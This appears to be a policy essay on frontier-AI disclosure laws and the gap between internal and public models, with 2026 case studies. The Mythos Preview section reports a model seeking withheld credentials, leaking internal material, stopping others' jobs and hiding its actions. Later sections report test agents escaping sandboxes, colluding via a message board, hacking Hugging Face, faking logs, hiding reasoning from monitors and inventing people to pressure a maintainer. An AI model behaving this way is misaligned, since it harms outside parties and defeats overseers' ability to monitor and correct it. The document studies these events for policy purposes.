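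The laws require more if something goes wrong. Suppose that in April the model disables a monitoring tool and hides what it has done. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the company must report this only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The company would make this judgement itself. It would have 15 days from discovering a reportable incident to tell California, and 72 hours from reasonably believing one had occurred to tell New York. Both states would require it to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

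If the same model had taken only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, none of the three American measures would require reports about it, though it would still be above the EU's threshold.

### Why the gaps are hard to close

The first of the three gaps that Kwon and Casper describe is unclear scope, which the example of the hypothetical model in Dublin illustrates. They suggest defining coverage by what a system does. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, but regulators would struggle to check this from outside. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one that they rarely use.

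Another gap is that an assessment covers a model at one moment, but the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily, connects to new tools and fits into new workflows throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more than the January assessment showed. The company may not have to report this between its quarterly summaries, because it decides which changes are significant. European companies must update their assessments after a material change, but they also decide what is material. An internal model can go from experiment to daily use without the version numbers and launch dates that prompt a new review of a public product.

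Regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists, and this is the hardest gap to close. An agency usually establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents, but for an internal model, the facts that would show the law applies, such as training compute and use, are in those documents. New York's register solves this problem for companies but not for their models. Even when California receives a summary, SB 53 gives officials no independent way to check it against the underlying tests. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

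The Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53 as a policy of "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and has government bodies check their claims. This lets the state gather evidence before committing to stricter rules, which seems sensible when the technology changes every few months. So far, though, the state relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs stronger evaluation capacity, better information on serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement.

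### The laws in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That decision is consistent with the law's wording, which counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and property damage only on a catastrophic scale. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead.

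OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). A large developer may reasonably prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. The public can't yet judge how well the existing rule works because the state's first anonymised summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

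Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in late October, still listed 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Another bill would have the new office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks, so that a company could no longer comply by publishing and following a weak one. That bill was in committee in May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

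Congress could override all of these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

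*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed federal legislation of his own. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. Until Congress passes one, California can accept an equivalent or stricter federal incident reporting system in place of its own, so that companies don't report twice.

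### What a useful report would contain

None of these laws specifies in much detail what companies should write about an internal model. Charnock and colleagues list questions that companies could answer in public reports and in the confidential ones that SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code require. They generally recommend giving the public broad or redacted summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or auditors over secure channels.

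| Subject | What companies would report | What they could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing they use | Exact computing figures; for a short time, which family a new model belongs to |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; how much of their work experts check | Where in the training process models work, and how freely |
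| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Details that would help someone evade a filter or monitor |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; how many people have access; how staff report problems | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues would have companies start by answering four questions: what bad behaviour they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models differ in ability from public ones, which safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They admit that the last answer may reveal embarrassing gaps in oversight and might be better shared only with regulators.

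They prefer a regular report to a longer system card, because a system card appears only when a company releases a model and might leave out research that didn't contribute to it. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. After a quiet quarter, it could mostly confirm its previous safety case, while a big jump in ability would call for a full report. This schedule would catch the changes in Kwon and Casper's February example, as long as the company recognised them as significant, but it could also give companies a reason to rush their reports when changes come often.

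The list could intensify the race between developers. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish only rounded or relative figures, or give the numbers to regulators and auditors under confidentiality agreements. They consider the remaining danger minimal because outsiders would be better able to oversee safety. This answers only part of the worry, since better oversight of a company would not stop its rivals from reacting to what it publishes.

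Their choice of priorities is a better answer, because three of the four concern safeguards, which the race models suggest companies can share more safely than facts about capability. But a company that says human experts review only 5% of changes to its training code also tells its rivals how heavily it has automated its research. The company could give details like that to regulators and limit its public report to how it checks the changes that no human reviews.

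Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders without access to the models cannot easily confirm these reports. A company could understate what its internal model can do, and its report would look the same as an honest one.

### Employees as a check

An employee who has used the model can recognize when a report is false or missing. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, when those employees reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

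Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates and show the reports to directors and senior officers every quarter, withholding a report from any director or officer accused in it. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

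The whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any foundation model, meaning a general model trained on broad data, as long as the company has trained or started training at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. An employee of such a company could therefore warn the Attorney General about a dangerous internal model that is too small to appear in the quarterly summaries.

The chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. An engineer who discovers an unreported model while fixing a server may not qualify, and a contractor may not either. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53, but it is less help to those who see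 a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect staff who go public after other routes have failed, a protection the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had requested. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

Employee reporting adds more when more employees know about a hidden model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 400 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. If 40 people know, it falls to 33%. The real chances would probably be lower because colleagues influence one another. Kokotajlo fears that a small, secretive group will develop AGI. He expects only a few dozen people to know, which would also make a whistleblower less likely.

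### Does honesty pay?

Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later compare with the facts. To test this, suppose a company gains G by hiding a model and has a probability p of getting caught, in which case it loses L. The company does better by being honest only when pL is greater than G.

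Suppose the company with offices in three places gains $50 million by hiding its model for four months (120 days). The $50 million and the numbers of violations below are hypothetical. Each fine is the maximum under the law, except the Senate bill's, which is the minimum.

| Law | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of getting caught needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, five violations | $5 million | None is high enough |
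| RAISE, five violations | $13 million | None is high enough |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 120 days | $120 million | Above 42% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | Above 8.3% |

Under the state laws, the company would gain more than it lost even if it was certain to get caught. More whistleblowers would not help, because they raise the chance of getting caught (p), and the problem is that the penalty (L) is too small. New York's extra penalty for failing to register, $1,000 a day, would add $120,000. The European fine could deter the company, but only if the Act covered its model.

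Under the state laws, however, a company probably gains less than $50 million by lying. Reports to California are confidential, so a company that reports honestly can still hide the model from rivals and the public. Deceiving the state as well saves some paperwork, avoids awkward questions and removes a small risk of leaks. If that is worth only $400,000, a single $1 million fine is enough to deter lying whenever the chance of getting caught is above 40%. Confidential reporting thus partly makes up for the low fines by reducing what a company loses by being honest.

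Companies would have much more to gain by hiding a dangerous model if officials could act on what companies report. SB 53 does not let California stop a company from using a dangerous model, so a company risks little by reporting honestly. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the federal government block unsafe models. If that power extended to internal use, an honest report could set a company's research back by months. Fines that are adequate for a reporting law would then be far too small to deter companies from hiding models.

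A company that gets caught can also lose more than the fine, because customers may leave, staff may resign and legislators may write stricter rules. If these losses came to $1 billion, a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough to offset a $50 million gain from dishonesty. But these losses depend on the public finding out, and the reports are confidential. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would normally make the matter public, so the threat of one may deter a large company more than the fine it could lead to.

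Kwon and Casper list stronger penalties: fines that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems, and a ban on releasing new models until the company's internal ones comply. The ban would cost many developers the most. If the hypothetical company earned a tenth of its $20 billion annual revenue from a new model, each month of delay would cost it about $170 million. The ban would have little effect on a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

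## 2026: models withheld from the public but used inside the company

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's employees had already been using the model for six weeks and kept using it. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but GPT-2 was little help in building its successor. Mythos Preview was far better at research and engineering than Anthropic's earlier models, so withholding it left the company with a tool that most outsiders lacked.

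### Six weeks of internal use

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Employees could use a snapshot of earlier models as soon as its results during training looked good enough, but Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to add the 24-hour review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, only a small group could use the model during the review, and the company kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could have acted on internal systems.

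The reviewers ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. They also looked for signs that it was hiding its abilities and replayed a week of real coding requests from employees to see how it would respond. They found no evidence of a consistent hidden goal, but the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. Research leaders approved its use, and employees got the first early version on 24 February.

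The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in everyday work, partly because such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. Even at 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 responses would have only about a 10% chance of containing a case, while a test of 50,000 would almost certainly contain at least one. Anthropic's automated tester also had difficulty imitating very long working sessions, which worried the company most. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the review an important detail that others overlooked. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs beforehand.

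Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. The model searched for login details that staff had deliberately kept from it. It put internal technical material on a public website against an employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job, it stopped everyone's jobs. Very occasionally it hid what it had done, and monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate aim. The company admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use the early versions.

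Anthropic also described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. People give a more capable model harder work and wider access, and they check on it less often. It makes fewer mistakes, but each can do more damage. This applies to employees as much as to customers, and Anthropic's employees had given Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models.

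Before April, Anthropic gave early versions of the model to a few pilot users, and its outside testers included government organisations. METR may also have seen the model, because its assessment of the best internal models at four companies ran until 16 March.

The public had to wait longer for an account of the risks. Anthropic's first risk report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. Its policy left Anthropic to judge whether an internal model was risky enough to include. The company had not yet seen most of the incidents, but it was already concerned enough to hold Mythos Preview back for a day. In April it published an updated risk assessment, citing a rule that applies when it releases a much more capable model. If Mythos Preview had stayed entirely internal, the company could probably have waited for its next regular report.

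### The leak, Project Glasswing and the later release

Information about Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's capabilities, mentions leaked information that placed Mythos in a new "Capybara" tier above Opus, until then the company's top line. Anthropic published the detailed test results and the list of incidents with the announcement.

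Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. In an outside test, it became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing.

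Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help them fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The Blaze lists Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic could have released the model to the public without breaking its scaling policy.

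According to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, people without permission had reportedly already used Mythos. Anthropic has said its "eventual goal" is for users to deploy models of this class safely and at scale, but it did not answer when the journal asked whether that included the public. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to authorised users.

In June, about three and a half months after employees first got Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similar model to the public. This was Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. Because Anthropic sold this successor with filters, it never had to decide whether Mythos Preview itself was safe enough for everyone.

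### Government restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

Fable 5 soon became unavailable again. Late on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In *Tech Things*, the blogger theahura (2026) describes working with Fable that evening when a message appeared that the model no longer existed. Switching from a subscription to Anthropic's paid programming interface did not restore access.

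An order based on nationality could also affect a company's own employees, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, says the order may have delayed both internal and public use of Fable but did not delay development. The government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the post mentions no effect on OpenAI's own use of that model.

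If that is right, the restrictions did little to slow the work on stronger models. Customers lost access to Fable or had to wait for GPT-5.6 while training continued. Restricting access may be justified to keep a capability from foreign attackers, but it does not protect anyone from an accident inside the company.

### How large is the gap?

Companies publish launch dates but rarely say when their employees first got access to a model. GPT-4 is the only model in this table with dates for both internal use and general release. For the two Anthropic models, the table lists how long the public had been waiting as of the date given.

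| Model | When staff had it | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | From about August 2022, when training finished | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | None by late June 2026; selected partners from 7 April | At least 4 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Late September 2026 | None by 7 November 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

Anthropic measures its models' capabilities with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. These scores can show how much better an internal model is, which dates alone can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts AECI scores for public and internal models. Jacob Brinton used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, posted on 24 November, to estimate the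 gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

For each day, Brinton subtracted the best public score from the best internal score, then averaged the differences. For example, a company's staff have a model that scores 165 while the public has one that scores 160. After 20 days the company releases a model that scores 163, and 10 more days pass. The gap was 5 points for 20 days and 2 points for 10, so the average is 4.

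The average for Anthropic between late February and late September 2026 was about 5 points, or 5.4 when Brinton allowed for the period when Fable was unavailable. Internal models count from the day most employees could use them, so these figures exclude any head start a small research group had.

These points can be converted into months using AECI's growth rate. According to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, METR found that Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since then.

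| Growth rate | 5 points | 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 29 points a year (since October 2025) | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 15 points a year (before October 2025) | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |

The faster rate is better for estimating how far behind the public was in 2026, since it describes progress during the period Brinton studied. Given METR's uncertainty about how much progress sped up, the public could have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7 months behind. The slower rate shows how much progress 5 points would have represented a year or two earlier. If a company always released its models four months late, doubling the speed of progress would also double the capability gap between its internal and public models.

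Two other comparisons give similar results. Model 4 scored 178.6, 4.1 points more than Opus 5.5, the best public model that 新智元 lists. Earlier in the year, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as putting Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its previous trend, while the later Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 above it. The trend had risen a little between the two models, so Mythos Preview was somewhat less than 4.8 points ahead of Opus 4.7.

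A gap this small is sensitive to the choice of tests. Three of the 15 benchmarks used for Model 4 had flawed or unusually hard questions, and leaving them out raised its score by 1.1 points, more than a fifth of the average gap. All these figures also come from one company. What people can do with a model also depends on how much computing power they have, which the scores don't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. A company can therefore have a large advantage even on the day it releases its best model.

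Even a two-month gap can mislead people about where AI is heading. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the scores to a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the speed of progress. The internal models made that explanation much harder to believe, and METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### Should companies hold dangerous models back?

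The risk of hacking is the strongest reason to keep a model from the public, because defenders need time to repair the flaws it finds. Goldstein writes that Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that experts thought were highly secure. If Anthropic had released it in February, attackers could have started looking for those flaws on the same day as defenders.

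*Beware delaying public deployment* takes the opposing view that companies should not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its author is tentative about this and expects that further thought could change the conclusion. The post appeared on AI Futures Notes, which has links to the AI Futures Project, the publisher of Kokotajlo's 2025 essay against secrecy.

The post argues that a safety check just before release could come too late to prevent an AI from seizing power, either for itself or for the few people who control it. In this scenario, a company uses its best model to build a better one, releases that, and repeats the process. The models that do the research shape the goals of the models that follow. The seizure might happen only after a release, but by the time a system capable of it reaches the check, it may know how to appear safe or how to influence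 the people making the decision. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. Even without any of this, the company would be under great pressure to sell something so useful. The post concludes that the time to act is before a company hands its research over to a model it cannot trust.

A longer delay also gives outsiders less time to respond. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast the post uses as an example, a company and a few senior officials watch an internal model build a superintelligent successor while the public uses a model months older, and nobody else knows enough to intervene. According to the post, giving selected partners early access, as in Project Glasswing, has only part of the benefit of a release because most people still don't see what the model can do.

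As an example of how close these few people can be to the government, Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive hacking operations, though he doesn't say which models they used. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) also argues that decisions driven by fear of superintelligence make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. One blog's writers have come to share part of this criticism, even though they do fear superintelligence.

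The AI Futures post also criticizes laws for giving companies more reason to keep models internal for longer. SB 53, RAISE and the EU AI Act all require companies to do extra work before a public release. Making companies liable for harm their models cause could also encourage them to delay release, because internal research rarely harms outsiders directly.

Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He says this would not slow AI enough on its own, but that the rule is clear, would not badly hurt companies' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China. The AI Futures post suggests much the same in a footnote, but mainly for models that can do all or nearly all of AI research. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in February between releasing Mythos Preview and keeping it out of its research.

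The obvious objection to that choice is misuse, because using the best model for research is so valuable that a company might release it before the safeguards are ready. The AI Futures post grants that delays reduce misuse in the short term. It says their medium-term effect is unclear and their long-term effect is probably harmful, because society learns less about the risks and fewer defenders can prepare. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the risk of a global catastrophe was low. This seems too relaxed about a model that could attack major operating systems, because a wave of break-ins at banks and hospitals could do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe.

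Holding a model back from the public doesn't remove the risk of misuse, as the reported unauthorised access to Mythos shows. Slowing both release and internal use would leave fewer people able to misuse the model, but someone could still steal its weights. The right choice may also depend on the type of danger. The post suggests that biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in hacking.

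Copying by rivals is a harder objection for supporters of early release to answer. The AI Futures post calls it plausibly the biggest drawback, since rivals could use a released model to speed up their own research and catch up with the leader. The post suggests blocking customers from using a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But that would leave a loophole in Brinton's rule, because a company could release a version that refuses to help with AI research while its own staff used one that does. To close the loophole, the rule would have to give outsiders the same research abilities as employees, and rivals would get them too.

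A company that holds back its model avoids much of this copying and keeps all the research benefits. If it also slows its internal use, it gives up some of those benefits, and its competitors may catch up unless they slow down too. Brinton's rule, if enforced, would at least remove the secret lead that Fudenberg and Koh describe in their model of hidden development. Enforcing it would require officials to know which models a company's researchers were using, which is hard to learn under existing disclosure laws.

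Each approach also costs money. A company that holds back a model gives up sales and outside users' help in finding faults. The AI Futures post considers permanently keeping the public's models well behind, so that defenders always have better ones. This would be expensive and require great discipline, and a sudden release could leave society badly unprepared. Slowing internal use delays research. Brinton's rule would require companies to build safeguards and find computing power for every model they wanted to use in research. Anthropic trained Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026, so under the rule it would have had to launch three models publicly in about four months or do its research with older ones.

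Mythos Preview raises a further problem for Brinton, because employees discovered its worst behaviour by using it for real work. If they had not used it, customers might have discovered that behaviour on their own computers. The AI Futures post says internal use can help a company judge a model, but favours starting with less critical work than AI research. That seems a sensible compromise. Employees could first use the model on ordinary software and limit its access to company systems, so that they can find faults before it helps train its successor.

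### Staff who doubt the next models can be released

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies about whether to release them. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and another group favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

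The sources were worried about controlling the models. Reinforcement learning, a training method, rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model can also get better at cheating on them. Researchers have often caught cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for their monitors. They also said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that profit would take priority over safety.

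These claims come from anonymous people, and Mills gives no measurements for the models they describe. Two dozen sources are also too few to show how common the view is at companies with thousands of employees. However, some public evidence supports the claims. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models were behind the Hugging Face hack.

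An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That statement does not cover how OpenAI's own staff use a model before its release. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

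Anthropic's answer is close to the AI Futures argument. If employees are right that they can't control the strongest models, reserving those models for internal use would protect customers but leave the models where they have the most access to research systems. The option could still appeal to executives. Some people foresee companies keeping their strongest models and selling products for business, science or mathematics that draw on them. A company could then earn money from a model without releasing it, which would weaken the main commercial reason for closing the gap.

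## July to October 2026: accidents in tests of unreleased models

When employees told Axios in November 2026 that their companies' strongest models had become hard to contain, the public already knew of several cases. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never announced. OpenAI admitted this, and within about two weeks Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta had disclosed accidents of their own.

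### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. It switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

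The attack that followed involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. METR later estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

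OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and left messages for one another, and hundreds ended up working together. Between 11 and 13 July, according to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole login details for several of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used other people's accounts on four more services.

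Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but continued, while others refused to take part. The attack could not have raised their scores. Most of them already had the right codes and were trying to pass a second check on how they had found the codes, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, because the safeguards on American models hindered the analysis. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research systems.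 It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in progress, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server that supplied them with software. It removed their access, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

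Some of the secrecy was accidental and internal, because what one team knew did not reach the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, left most of this out. In it, the company called the research model "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026), but a week later it said it had never meant to release the model. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement did not cover everything the agents had done, and reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The company published its full account, including the missed warnings, on 26 August.

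### What METR could check

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work in its offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the models were looking for the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

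OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. This scope excluded the May warnings, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. METR did not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's work therefore gives good independent evidence of what the agents did over about six days, but hardly any evidence of why OpenAI failed to notice.

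Even within those limits, METR could not be sure that its records were complete. The agents had worked on ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of those METR examined contained faked entries. All the fakes it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out better ones. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so METR handed much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR did not notice them lying, but was not confident that it would have.

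As in METR's spring assessment, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model, and METR said the report noted every cut that mattered to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Accidents elsewhere

Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside company, Irregular, was online by mistake.

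Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's live data. It kept going after concluding that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

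At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both. Anthropic thought the models might have explained away signs that the targets were real, and found them willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By September it had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

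Meta's case also involved Irregular. The Information reported on 6 August that one of Meta's models had got online during a test and exploited a security flaw, and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). According to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta itself disclosed the incident on 5 August, and the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta did not identify the organisation its model had hacked. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement very brief and vague.

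AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

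AISI had mistakenly made some of the challenges look impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards such methods, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

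Several of these models were already in use outside the companies that built them. But the testers were running them without the usual safeguards, and the public could not get them in that form.

### How long the public waited

| Event | Began | Testers first noticed | Public told | Delay from start | Delay from noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised message board | 12 May | Late May | 5 August | 85 days | About 10 weeks |
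| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days | 2 days |
| Earliest Anthropic incident | April | 23 July | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks | 7 days |
| AISI test | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days | 7 days |

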